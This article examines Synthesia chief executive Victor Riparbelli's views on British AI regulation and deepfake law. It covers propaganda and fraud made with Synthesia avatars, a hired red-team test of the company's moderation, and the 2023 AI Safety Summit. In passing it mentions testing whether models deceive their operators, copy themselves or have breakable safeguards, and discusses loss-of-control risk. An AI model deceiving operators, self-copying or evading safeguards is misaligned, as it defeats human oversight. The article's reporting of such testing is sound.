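# Victor Riparbelli on British AI regulation and the criminalization of harmful deepfakes

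## Riparbelli, Synthesia and British AI policy up to 2023

Victor Riparbelli is a Danish entrepreneur who co-founded Synthesia in 2017 and is its chief executive. The London company's software makes videos of lifelike AI presenters. Since 2022 he has spoken publicly about how Britain should regulate AI and which uses of deepfakes should be crimes. A deepfake makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not. Synthetic media is a wider term for any video, image, sound or text that a computer has made in whole or in part, harmful or not. Riparbelli has a business reason to distinguish the two terms, because Synthesia sells synthetic media and forbids anyone to recreate a person without that person's consent.

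Synthesia's customers type a script and pick a presenter, and the software returns a video of that presenter speaking the words. Some presenters are custom avatars, which copy a particular person, such as the customer's head of sales. Others are stock avatars, which any customer may use and which are based on actors who agreed to the use of their faces. In 2022 Synthesia told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that more than 10,000 companies used the platform, from small firms to members of the FTSE 100, mostly for purposes such as training, marketing and sales.

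Riparbelli therefore has a commercial stake in how AI is regulated, which matters when weighing his views. A general AI law would impose costs on Synthesia however its customers used the product, whereas a law against misusing AI would impose them on the people who misuse it. A ban on sexual deepfakes would cost the company almost nothing, since its terms of service already prohibit adult entertainment. A rule requiring all AI video companies to screen their output would probably hurt Synthesia less than its rivals, because Synthesia already pays for screening. Large companies buy from suppliers they trust, which also gives him a reason to want the law to punish the worst uses of the technology severely. His interests may often coincide with the public's.

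### What Synthesia told Ofcom in 2022

Ofcom asked online services how they dealt with illegal content, ahead of the law that became the Online Safety Act. Synthesia began its answer by saying that it did not share the Silicon Valley idea of the internet as a "public town square" where anything goes. It pointed Ofcom to an essay by Riparbelli on ethical synthetic media, and said its terms of service went further than the law required.

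Synthesia's first safeguard was to refuse to recreate anyone without that person's explicit, recorded consent. Its second was to check every video internally before the customer received it. Software handled the bulk of the screening, and staff moderators handled the cases that depended on context.

Stock avatars had tighter limits, which the company said were meant to protect the actors. Customers could not make these avatars promote tobacco or gambling, recount first-person experiences, or talk about religion, race, politics, gender or sexuality. In 2022 the company also planned to verify its customers' identities, but had not yet done so.

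These rules were unusually strict for an internet company, but Synthesia gave Ofcom no figures for how many videos it refused or how many bad ones it missed. It also left blank the questions about complaints and about who inside the company made decisions on safety. Recorded consent protects people from having their faces copied without permission, but it does little for an actor who has given permission once. The actor's avatar can then read any script that gets past the moderators, so the actor has to rely on their screening.

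### The videos that got past the screening

Within months, the screening had publicly failed. The most detailed account is *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, a report by Graphika, a company that tracks online influence campaigns. In late 2022, its analysts were following Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese spam operation, when they found two videos from a news outlet called Wolf News. One accused the US government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other praised cooperation between China and the United States. The analysts first thought the two newsreaders were paid actors, but a reverse image search found the same faces in unrelated advertisements. In one advertisement, the male newsreader introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar. Both faces were on Synthesia's website, under the names Anna and Jason.

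The videos were weak propaganda. None had more than 300 views, and the scripts were full of grammatical mistakes. Graphika thought the operators were mainly attracted by speed and low cost, since a Synthesia subscription started at $30 a month. Yet Synthesia said on its website at the time that it would "not offer our software for public use" and that it released videos only to trusted clients.

Other users soon did the same thing. In January 2023, videos appeared in which avatars urged the people of Burkina Faso to support the country's military rulers. "My name is Alisha and I'm a Pan-Africanist," one of them began, according to a VICE report preserved in the AI Incident Database. In a second clip, several avatars read the same script. Synthesia banned the user but would not say who it was.

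The Venezuelan case shows that low view counts online did not always mean limited reach. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) described an invented channel, House of News en Español, whose English-speaking avatar asked whether the media had exaggerated the country's poverty. Venezuelan state television showed the videos as if they came from a genuine American news outlet, so clips that would have gone unnoticed on YouTube were broadcast nationally.

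Riparbelli responded that the Wolf News videos broke Synthesia's terms of service, and he called on policymakers to set rules for this kind of content. He also defended the moderators, telling a reporter who showed him one of the videos, "It's very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation." He expected it to get harder. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* likewise said that moderators can spot hate speech or explicit material, but that propaganda is subtler. It reported that the monitoring department had four people.

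His point about misinformation is partly fair, since a moderator in London cannot readily check a claim about the Venezuelan economy. But the company's rules did not require that check. They barred stock avatars from talking about politics at all, whether or not the claims were true, and a script about American gun policy is plainly political. The company failed to enforce a fairly easy rule, and having a staff of four for more than 10,000 client companies partly explains why.

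The failure also harmed actors, which the view counts don't measure. Mark Torres, a creative director in London who had modeled for Synthesia, told The Guardian that he had "never felt so violated and vulnerable" after he saw one of the propaganda clips, as Futurism reported. Torres had consented to the avatar but not to the words it spoke. Such a clip is a deepfake of the actor under the definition given above, and Synthesia's consent rule did not prevent it.

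Fraudsters also used the avatars. In April 2023 the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation ordered Maxpread Technologies to stop selling an investment scheme that supposedly used AI to trade cryptocurrency and promised returns of at least 0.6% a day. The scheme paid old investors with new investors' money. According to the department's announcement, *DFPI Launches Sweep of Investment Fraud Claiming Ties to Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Maxpread had also passed off an AI avatar, reading from a script, as its chief executive. The announcement did not name the avatar's maker, but CoinMarketCap, a cryptocurrency data site, reported that the regulator had identified the avatar as a Synthesia product.

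### The pro-innovation approach

On March 29, 2023, five weeks after Semafor reported Riparbelli's call for rules, the British government explained why it would not write a general AI law. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, published the explanation in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, which is a policy statement that ministers present to Parliament. It set out five principles for the use of AI in any industry. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable. Organizations should be suitably open about when and how they use AI, and able to explain the results. The systems should treat people fairly. Somebody should oversee each system and answer for what it does. People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

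Existing regulators would each apply the principles in their own field, with no new AI regulator to enforce them, an arrangement known as sector-led regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) named regulators including the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Ofcom, the Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

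Ministers justified this choice by arguing that the risk of an AI system depends on how people use it. Using a chatbot to summarize an article, for example, carries different risks from using it to give medical advice. They therefore wanted rules to apply to uses, and thought the regulators who already knew medicine or finance were best placed to judge the uses in their fields. They also argued that the technology was changing so fast that a statute might soon be out of date, and that "rigid and onerous" requirements could hold back British companies in the meantime. Britain was free to set its own rules after leaving the European Union, and ministers hoped that a lighter regime would attract foreign AI businesses.

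The policy was provisional. The government expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period, unless monitoring showed that they didn't need one. It planned central teams to watch for new risks and for gaps between regulators, and a "sandbox" in which companies could get help from several regulators while bringing a product to market. It also conceded the main weakness of the existing arrangements, which was that AI in Britain came under a "complex patchwork" of laws. Businesses had complained that the lack of rules covering all sectors left them uncertain.

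Several British regulators each cover some misuses of a tool like Synthesia's. If somebody uses it to clone a real person without permission, the ICO has grounds to intervene, because a recognizable face or voice is personal data. If the avatar poses as a doctor and recommends a useless pill, the CMA can treat the video as a misleading sales practice. The FCA can pursue an unlawful investment promotion, although most cryptocurrency advertising came under its remit only in October 2023. Ofcom can act against a British broadcaster that airs a misleading video. The Health and Safety Executive might also take an interest if an employer's AI training video taught staff to handle a machine dangerously.

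In nearly all these cases the regulator would be dealing with the person who used the video, and the tool would be incidental. The same was true of the Californian order against Maxpread. For the regulator, the offense was selling unqualified securities with false statements, one of which was the avatar. Hiring an actor, as another company in the same sweep did, would have been no better. The white paper's argument is most persuasive in cases like this, because a financial regulator does not need an AI law to stop fraud.

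Wolf News is much harder to match to a regulator. Nobody in the videos was selling anything, so neither the CMA nor the FCA had an obvious role. No British channel broadcast them. The newsreaders were fictional, so no impersonated public figure could complain to the ICO, and the actors had agreed to be avatars. The message was crude but lawful political opinion, and the audience was mostly outside Britain. The Online Safety Act, then still before Parliament, dealt chiefly with the services where people share and search for material, and much less with the tools used to make it. Synthesia closed the account itself, but it is not clear that any British regulator could have acted, even though a British company had supplied the faces for a foreign propaganda campaign.

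### Moderation at the point of creation

Synthesia's own remedy for that gap is moderation at the point of creation, which means checking a script or video before the tool produces or releases it. Social networks instead look for harmful material after somebody has posted it, when copies may already be spreading. In *Navigating the complexities of content moderation*, Alexandru Voica (2024), the company's policy chief, traced Synthesia's approach to a decision that Riparbelli and his co-founders made when they started the company.

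Synthesia argued its case to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that drew up voluntary guidelines for synthetic media in 2023 and then asked eleven organizations how they were applying them. According to Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*, the company wanted its business to be sustainable and ethical, and grouped its controls under consent, control and collaboration. It sorted content into the obviously harmful, the obviously harmless and a "gray zone," which included some videos on sexual health and cryptocurrency. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) set out the nonprofit's lessons from the eleven cases. They agreed with Synthesia's main point, that checking content at the point of creation adds a layer of protection to whatever social networks do later and may prevent some harmful videos from being made.

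They also reported the opposing view, that moderation so far upstream stifles expression and gives too much power to a few companies. They answered that companies making such judgments should publish how they make them, above all in the gray zone, and doubted that voluntary commitments alone would bring this about. The objection has less force against Synthesia than against most companies, because a business that sells training videos loses little by refusing political content, and the customers it turns away can find another tool. But this also limits what moderation can achieve, since propagandists can switch tools too, and some tools run on private computers where nobody screens anything.

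Synthesia tightened its rules after Graphika's report. Voica described the change as a ban on political content with stock avatars and on news-like content from any account below the enterprise tier. The political ban was hardly new, since the company had told Ofcom in 2022 that it already barred stock avatars from politics. The news restriction was new and sensible, because moderators could check whether a report looks like news and who is asking for it, which is easier than answering Riparbelli's difficult question of whether it is true.

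The best evidence that the controls improved comes from a test in mid-2024. Synthesia hired two outside investigators, one a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, to spend a month trying to make harmful videos with its system. By Voica's account, Synthesia stopped every attempt at polarizing news-style content and every pitch for a dubious cryptocurrency, the kinds of video that had embarrassed the company a year earlier. One video with false claims about COVID-19 got through because a human moderator mistakenly approved it after the software had flagged it. By then a tenth of the company's staff worked on trust and safety. Synthesia paid for the test and published the results itself, and two people working for a month are a weaker adversary than a well-funded state, but the contrast with 2022 is still considerable.

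Synthesia allows only news organizations to use stock avatars for reporting, so in the test its system also rejected an accurate video on current affairs, citing the company's misinformation policy. Synthesia has since added an appeals process. A private company may refuse accurate news as a house rule, but the objection about free expression would be far more serious if Parliament required every maker of video software to do the same.

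The controls have since had to cover technology that Synthesia does not own. Voica, writing for Synthesia (2026) in June, explained that the company once built most of its AI itself but now also offers video and image models from other developers, so some safety features come from those suppliers. The company has recast its principles as "Review, Report, and React," with more weight on outside audits and on tracing each video to the person and organization that made it, though the tracing system was still being built. In its public statement of commitments, *AI you can trust. Always*, Synthesia keeps the consent requirement and the check before release, and accepts that it remains answerable for what happens on its platform whichever model made the video. Neither document gives figures for how many harmful videos the checks stop or miss, and Synthesia also left these out of its answer to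 Ofcom in 2022.

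## His proposal to punish harmful intent, and Britain's sexual deepfake offences

Synthesia can refuse to copy a person's face without consent, but it cannot control what people do with other software, so Riparbelli looked to criminal law for that. In *On Regulation of Synthetic Media*, an essay dated October 13, 2023 on Synthesia's website, he argued that governments should define crimes by a person's intent, not by the algorithm they use.

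His main reason was that nobody can clearly separate AI-generated media from other media. The video in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi appears drunk was ordinary footage that somebody had slowed down. People had faked pornography with simple photo editors for decades. A phone that removes a stranger from a family photo may use the same kind of technology as a malicious deepfake. A law about particular algorithms would therefore miss some harmful fakes and cover many harmless pictures.

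Riparbelli wanted governments to update existing laws on harassment, discrimination, fraud and election interference, and close the gaps that let offenders escape. He thought they should consider harsher penalties for people who use AI to fake harmful images, much as courts punish crimes more severely when hatred motivates them. He also expected companies to take "reasonable steps" against misuse, such as moderating content and checking identities, but he did not say whether the law should require these steps.

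Riparbelli makes a good case against regulating algorithms, but harsher penalties for using AI would undermine it. A judge who had to lengthen a sentence because the offender used AI would first have to decide what counts as AI, which is the question Riparbelli wanted to avoid. The comparison with hate crime doesn't justify harsher penalties, because hatred is a motive and AI is a tool. A fake nude made by hand in Photoshop can humiliate a woman just as much. AI does let one person produce far more images, but a court can consider the number of images without asking how the offender made them.

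### The gap in the law on sharing

Riparbelli's one British example of a gap was that sharing altered nudes of someone was not a crime in the UK. He was broadly right about England and Wales. UK ministers later said in *Government cracks down on 'deepfakes' creation* (2024) that the Online Safety Act had criminalized the sharing of deepfake intimate images "for the first time". Before that, victims had to rely on laws against harassment and similar wrongs. Riparbelli acknowledged these laws but considered them hard to enforce.

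He was wrong about Scotland. Under the *Abusive Behaviour and Sexual Harm (Scotland) Act 2016*, in force since July 2017, it is a crime to disclose an intimate photograph or film of another person, either intending to cause fear, alarm or distress or being reckless about causing it. The maximum sentence is five years. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the offence covers altered photographs but not entirely computer-generated pictures. A man who pasted a colleague's face onto a pornographic photo and sent it around the office could therefore go to prison, but he would not have broken this law if he had generated the same picture from scratch. Only the technique differs, so the Scottish law illustrates the problem Riparbelli was describing.

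When his essay appeared, Parliament had already approved a bill that would make it a crime in England and Wales to share intimate deepfakes without consent. The bill became law 13 days later as the Online Safety Act, which also puts safety duties on online services. Its sharing offences took effect on January 31, 2024, as additions to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. A person commits the basic offence by intentionally sharing an image, real or fake, that shows or appears to show someone in an intimate state, if that person does not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that they do. The maximum sentence is six months, and a sharer who proves they had a reasonable excuse is not guilty.

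The maximum rises to two years if the sharer intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. Threatening to share an image also carries up to two years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the image exists.

The basic crime is a consent-based offence, which depends on the absence of consent, whatever the purpose. The versions that require proof of a purpose are intent-based offences. Parliament thus gave intent a large role, as Riparbelli wanted, but used it to decide how severely to punish people rather than whether they had committed a crime. It did not adopt his suggestion of a higher penalty for using AI.

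The new law did not cover people who made such images and kept them to themselves. Suppose a man uses an app to fabricate an intimate image of a colleague without her consent (a sexual deepfake), stores it on his laptop and never shows it to anyone. In early 2024 he would have committed none of these offences. The Scottish law did not cover him either, because it too dealt only with disclosure and threats.

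### From intent to consent

At a Fortune magazine conference in London on April 15, 2024, Riparbelli said of the technology, "this will be used by bad people to do bad things" (Sloan, 2024, *AI platforms are grappling with a flood of user-generated content*). He said that nobody could use Synthesia to clone a person from a YouTube video. He expected people to take years to work out "what's right and what's wrong", and thought the industry and lawmakers would need time to agree on rules.

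The next day, the government announced a creation offence that would have applied to anyone who made a sexual deepfake of an adult "maliciously and without consent". The penalty would have been an unlimited fine, with prison possible only if the offender also shared the image. As the government described it, prosecutors would have had to show that the man in the example wanted to alarm, humiliate or distress his colleague, and he could plausibly reply that he never meant her to find out.

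Ministers put the proposal into the Criminal Justice Bill, which fell when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called a general election in May. Even so, the announcement had some effect, since the largest website for sexual deepfakes soon blocked visitors from Britain.

Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, then introduced her own bill, and Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, helped make the case for it. They wanted a consent-based offence that would cover both making a sexual deepfake and asking someone else to make one. McGlynn argued that the wrong is using a woman's sexual identity without her consent, and that it is the same whether the man is hostile to her, attracted to her or showing off to friends. She compared it to voyeurism, which harms the victim even if the voyeur keeps the footage to himself. A deepfake also remains a threat, because its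 maker can share it at any time and a hacker can steal it.

Her practical argument was that police are less likely to pursue a case if they must prove a motive. This is probably the most persuasive point in the debate, because a man's purpose in making a private image is often mixed and known only to him, while the woman it depicts can tell the police that she never agreed to it.

Opponents replied that making an image for private use is close to having a sexual fantasy, and that the state should not punish fantasies. They also worried about criminalizing teenagers and doubted that police could enforce the law. McGlynn answered that a digital file, unlike a fantasy, can leak, and that prosecutors already have guidance on when to charge young people. She conceded that police would normally learn of an image only if somebody came across it. Careful offenders may therefore escape, but so may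 voyeurs, and few people think voyeurism should be legal.

The new Labour government had promised to ban the creation of sexual deepfakes, but it did not at first accept the consent-based version. In January 2025, the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones confirmed in *Intimate Image Abuse and Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* that sharing them was a crime but making them was not. Ministers then proposed an offence in the Data (Use and Access) Bill. According to Solicitors Journal's *New law strengthens protection for victims of sexually explicit deepfakes*, it applied to people who acted for gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, and carried an unlimited fine. It would have covered the man in the example if prosecutors could prove that he made the image for gratification, but he might have said that it was a joke or that he was trying out the app.

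In February 2025 the government conceded in a Lords debate and, Durham University reported, agreed to adopt McGlynn and Owen's draft. The resulting section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it a crime to intentionally create a fake intimate image of another adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Requesting such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it and wherever in the world the other person is. Each offence carries up to six months in prison, a fine or both. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, and ministers must review within two years how that exception is working.

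Both offences took effect in England and Wales on February 6, 2026. If the man makes his image after that date, he is guilty whatever his motive. But prosecutors must bring the case within three years of the day he made the image, and within six months of having enough evidence. If the colleague finds the file four years later, it is too late to charge the man with creating it.

It is unclear whether the man would be guilty under Riparbelli's proposal, because Riparbelli used "intent" loosely. He contrasted it with technology, never with consent. If he meant that prosecutors should have to prove a wish to cause harm, the man would probably go free. But Riparbelli also called sharing altered nudes "clearly" a bad-faith action without asking why anyone did it, which suggests that he might regard acting without permission as bad intent in itself. This is an inference, because he did not comment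 directly on the creation offence in his essay or in his reported remarks in London.

Synthesia's own rule requires consent whatever the motive, so a customer could not clone a colleague even for a surprise birthday video. Voica (2024) also treated consent as the central issue in *Gen AI apps are cloning your likeness without consent*, a March article giving his own views. He described the case of Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian student whose YouTube videos somebody had fed into a commercial cloning platform. An avatar with her face was praising Russia's military on Chinese social media.

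Voica argued that governments should not allow companies to release video or voice cloning products that work without the subject's consent. He also suggested labels telling people where and for how long a company would store their likeness, and a way to opt out. His position was stricter than Riparbelli's call for "reasonable steps".

### Rules for the tools

Voica's example also fits poorly with a claim in Riparbelli's essay. Riparbelli wrote, without giving figures, that almost all misuse of deepfake technology came from open-source projects such as DeepFaceLab, not from commercial products. He considered open-source software almost impossible to regulate because anyone can download it and run it privately.

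The claim was doubtful even in 2023. Graphika, the company that had exposed the Wolf News videos, counted more than 24 million visitors in September of that year to 34 websites offering fake intimate images. Many of these sites were businesses that advertised on social networks and charged for their services. Some probably ran on open-source models, so Riparbelli may have been right about where much of the code came from. But a business needs customers, advertising and a way to take payments, so the authorities can stop it in several ways that would not work against someone running free software at home.

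By January 2026 the claim was even harder to defend. People were using Grok, a mainstream commercial chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. The law firm Mills & Reeve objected to press coverage suggesting that lawmakers had failed to anticipate the problem, and pointed to the 2025 Act and the Online Safety Act. Parliament had passed the creation offence by then, but ministers had not yet brought it into force. Users who posted the images could face the sharing offence, but the creation offence did not apply to images made before February 6, even if users kept them.

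The Online Safety Act's duties are a poor fit for image-making tools because they apply mainly to services where users see one another's content, such as social networks, to search engines, and to sites that publish pornography. These services must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. They must also work to prevent users from coming across material involving crimes on a list of "priority offences". Sharing intimate images joined the list in September 2024. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, said that the government planned to add the creation and requesting offences.

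A video generator that only gives customers a finished file does not clearly belong in any of these categories. The duties may apply if users can browse each other's videos or if the tool produces pornography. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported in April that AI chatbots would come within the rules on illegal content, and that platforms would have to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. It remains unsettled whether a standalone video tool like Synthesia's has duties under the Act.

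Beatriz Kira, a law lecturer at the University of Sussex, had criticized this approach two years earlier. She argued that removing an image from a social network gives the victim little redress, because the harm has already happened (Kossowska, 2024, *Sussex AI Seminar X Beatriz Kira*). She wanted the law to require content moderation in every AI deepfake tool open to the public. Compulsory moderation at the point of creation would do more to prevent harm than Riparbelli's "reasonable steps" if those steps were voluntary, but it would also burden many harmless tools.

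Parliament chose a narrower rule in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Since June 29, 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, given all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied it for that use. The maximum sentence is three years. A company director who agreed to the offence or connived at it is personally liable.

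A supplier can avoid conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool without the subject's consent. In 2023, Riparbelli had asked companies to take reasonable steps, but the defense requires a company to take all of them. In the example, the app's maker could face three years in prison, while the man who used it could face six months. This seems fair, since the maker may have supplied thousands of such men.

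The offence is unlikely to apply to Synthesia, because a reasonable person would not think that software for corporate training videos exists to produce nudes. General-purpose image generators with weak filters are a harder case. Hanson and Levitt wrote that the ban would cover chatbots, websites and AI models as well as apps, but courts will have to decide how permissive a general tool must be before a reasonable person would think its maker supplied it to produce nudes.

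These laws largely support Riparbelli's claim that legislators do not need to define AI. The creation offence applies to any fake that looks like a photograph or film of the victim, whether the offender used AI or Photoshop, and the ban on tools applies to any program or service with the forbidden use. But these technology-neutral laws go beyond punishing harmful intent, because Parliament criminalized creation regardless of motive and targeted the suppliers of tools as well as the people who misused them.

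### Deepfakes that are not sexual

All these offences concern intimate images, but by late 2026 the debate had turned to other kinds of deepfake. On November 30, the performers' union Equity published an open letter to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, signed by actors including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench. Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, put the number of signatories at more than 6,000. The signatories asked for "personality rights", which would let people object to unauthorized AI replicas of themselves. According to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), the rights would cover a person's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement, and would protect politicians and the general public as well as performers.

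The letter's claim that "there are no protections in place" is an exaggeration. Data protection law covers a recognizable face, and a victim can sue over a defamatory video. But no British law gives people a general right to control replicas of themselves, and suing an anonymous account is expensive and often futile. A new right would help someone like Mark Torres, who had agreed to his Synthesia avatar but not to its propaganda script, only if it covered the avatar's words as well as his face.

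On the same day, ministers rejected calls in the House of Lords for a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians. They said there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online, Mortimer (2026) reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*. Supporters of a ban cited the case of George Freeman, a Conservative member of Parliament. In October 2025 a fake video had shown him defecting to Reform UK, a rival party. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who told him it did not meet the legal test for a crime.

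Riparbelli's essay had listed "meddling in our democracy" among the wrongs that were already crimes in most countries. Freeman's experience suggests that British law had a serious gap here too. The Online Safety Act makes it an offence to knowingly send false information, but only if the sender intends to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. Someone who wants to mislead voters about a politician's party may not intend such harm.

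The ministers' objection is weaker against a law like the one Riparbelli proposed. Freeman knew he had not defected, and a court could establish this without determining whether AI made the video. Prosecutors would still have to identify who posted it and prove that the person meant to deceive voters, which is the difficulty McGlynn had raised about motive. But consent would be a poor test for political videos, because it would let politicians forbid satire of themselves. Riparbelli's emphasis on intent therefore suits political deepfakes better than sexual ones.

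## The 2023 AI Safety Summit and his case for the British approach

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit on November 1 and 2, 2023, less than three weeks after Riparbelli published his essay on harmful intent. The summit was held at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center, and addressed dangers that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, might cause without anyone intending them. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

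On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories, including the United States and China, saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most advanced models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned bias, privacy and deceptive content, and said countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. On the second day, leading AI companies agreed that governments could test their next models before release.

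Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to do this kind of testing. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether its safeguards were easy to break, and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself. It would also do safety research and share information with other governments and companies. But it was not a regulator and could not block a model's release, and it would not certify any model as safe. The government has since renamed it the AI Security Institute.

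The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of attendees, does not include Synthesia. It names organizations, not people, so it does not settle whether Riparbelli was there. No statement by him about the summit is known from those weeks. A week after the summit, he was due to give the opening talk at a London conference, but the talk's listing, the AI Accelerator Institute's *Building generative media on ethical and secure foundations* (2023), does not mention the summit.

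### "Pointless debates"

Riparbelli made his fullest case for the British approach in April 2024. On April 16, he gave evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, and the next day Fortune published his article *The U.S. and China are leading the world in AI innovation* (2024). He praised the British government for addressing "real-world risks" instead of banning uses of AI in advance or "getting lost in pointless debates around existential risks". An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

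This was an odd description of a government that had just held an international summit partly about such risks. A week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted a statement by hundreds of experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He added that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. In her foreword to the plan for the institute, Donelan quoted the codebreaker I. J. Good as saying that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

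Riparbelli's claims about regulation were better supported. Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The 2023 white paper was mostly about everyday uses of AI. But ministers had begun to consider stricter rules by the time Riparbelli's article appeared. Computer Weekly reported that, in their response to the white paper consultation, they said countries would want some binding measures if AI capabilities kept growing exponentially and voluntary measures proved inadequate.

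Sunak argued for acting even though he called loss of control of AI unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it. A small chance of enormous harm can justify a modest expense, which is why people insure their houses against fire. The companies building the technology were among those warning about it, but competition gave them a reason to move fast.

A summit session on loss of control concluded that the models of the time posed no existential risk, according to the UK government's summary of the discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The models needed human prompting, generally failed at long-term planning and could do little in the real world. Participants expected these limits to weaken, as they since have, and thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models.

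Riparbelli prefers to list the outcomes nobody wants and work backwards to the law. This suits deepfakes, because the harm is familiar and Parliament can amend the law if the first version fails, but it is much less suited to a catastrophe, because there might be no chance to fix the law afterwards. Somebody has to look for dangerous abilities before a model is in use, and that was the institute's purpose.

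Some researchers thought the extreme risks were getting too much attention, and that speculative dangers would distract governments from the people AI is already hurting. One academic in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* said that killer robots were not high on their list of worries and that hype was harmful, but called the summit a good start. The British government addressed both kinds of risk, however. The Online Safety Act, with its offences for sharing sexual deepfakes, became law on the day of Sunak's speech. Most of the money did not go to safety either, as Sunak cited £100 million for the safety taskforce that became the institute and almost £1 billion for a supercomputer.

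Riparbelli was milder in person than in his article. The day before it appeared, he told the committee that "sci-fi ideas" about AI were an important part of the discussion but should make up maybe 10% of it, with the rest about known harms. He did not explain the figure. TIME reported that at a dinner in autumn 2024 he said both present problems and "Terminator-style scenarios" deserved attention. The article probably overstated his view, since someone who thought the subject pointless would not give it a tenth of the discussion.

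### What he told Parliament

The Business and Trade Committee was examining industrial policy, and its members wanted to know what would keep companies like Synthesia in Britain. Riparbelli said that what he had seen of British plans for AI regulation was "very reasonable", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). He gave few details of the plans, which he admitted were "very much up in the air". He mainly supported his view by comparing Britain with the European Union, where he said people had discussed limiting the size of models that developers could train. He thought such limits were arbitrary and might be out of date within six months. His objection is reasonable because size is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can check a model's size before anyone uses it, whereas harmful outcomes become visible only later.

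His claim about founders leaving Europe had even less support. "Everyone is fleeing," he said, without naming a company that had left or giving any figures. His own move from Denmark doesn't support the claim either. He moved eight years earlier, before the EU had an AI law, and attributed the decision to London's academic talent and its position as a financial center. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is a counterexample.

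He argued more carefully that governments are bad at picking winners. A few technology companies earn most of the industry's returns, and it is very hard to identify them early. If it were easy, he said, venture capitalists would be making even more money than they are. His argument is plausible, though it rests on how the industry works rather than on data.

Synthesia's own history supports only part of Riparbelli's argument. The company struggled in its early years to find investors for what looked like a science project, but had since raised about $160 million, nearly all from the United States. This suggests that early success is hard to predict. It doesn't establish his other claim, that private investors predict it better than governments, because many of them had missed Synthesia too.

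Riparbelli therefore wanted the government to subsidize experiments by new companies that could not raise money, and to give successful companies reasons to stay. The second policy would help Synthesia, which was already worth more than a billion dollars. He said that capital was "not the issue" for the best companies. Tech Nation (2025), a British network for start-ups, named access to capital and talent as the two biggest obstacles for AI founders. Both claims may be true, since Riparbelli was speaking only of the strongest companies. But in Fortune he wrote that the cost of computing could be prohibitive even for companies like Synthesia, which is hard to reconcile with what he had told the committee a day earlier.

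### Cheaper computing

In both places, Riparbelli's first request was for subsidized computing. Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. He wrote that training Meta's Llama 2 models had taken 3 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour), and that renting the same capacity would cost about $15 million to $20 million.

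The start-up would have to pay that hourly price for 3 million hours of computing, perhaps before it had anything to sell. The total would have been 9% to 13% of all the money Synthesia had raised, and Riparbelli's figure left out storage and operating costs. Every dollar off the hourly price would save $3 million. However, few start-ups need to train a model like Llama 2 from scratch. Meta let most businesses download it for free, and adapting an existing model takes far less computing.

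Riparbelli wanted the government to offer credits or reduced rates through commercial cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He opposed new public supercomputers, saying in Fortune that "no one will use them" and telling the committee that "no serious company" would. He thought start-ups needed easy access to computing, which is a reasonable concern when companies must apply to use a public machine. But his alternative would have sent British public money to American companies without giving Britain any computers of its own.

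The government built the supercomputers. Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol, opened in July 2025. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that after a year the machine had run around 1,000 projects for more than 4,000 users, and that demand had exceeded its operators' expectations. The users included start-ups and other small companies. The university runs the machine and has an interest in calling it a success, but these numbers contradict the prediction in Fortune. The version of the prediction Riparbelli gave the committee is harder to test, because the university's totals combine companies with academics and he did not define a "serious" company.

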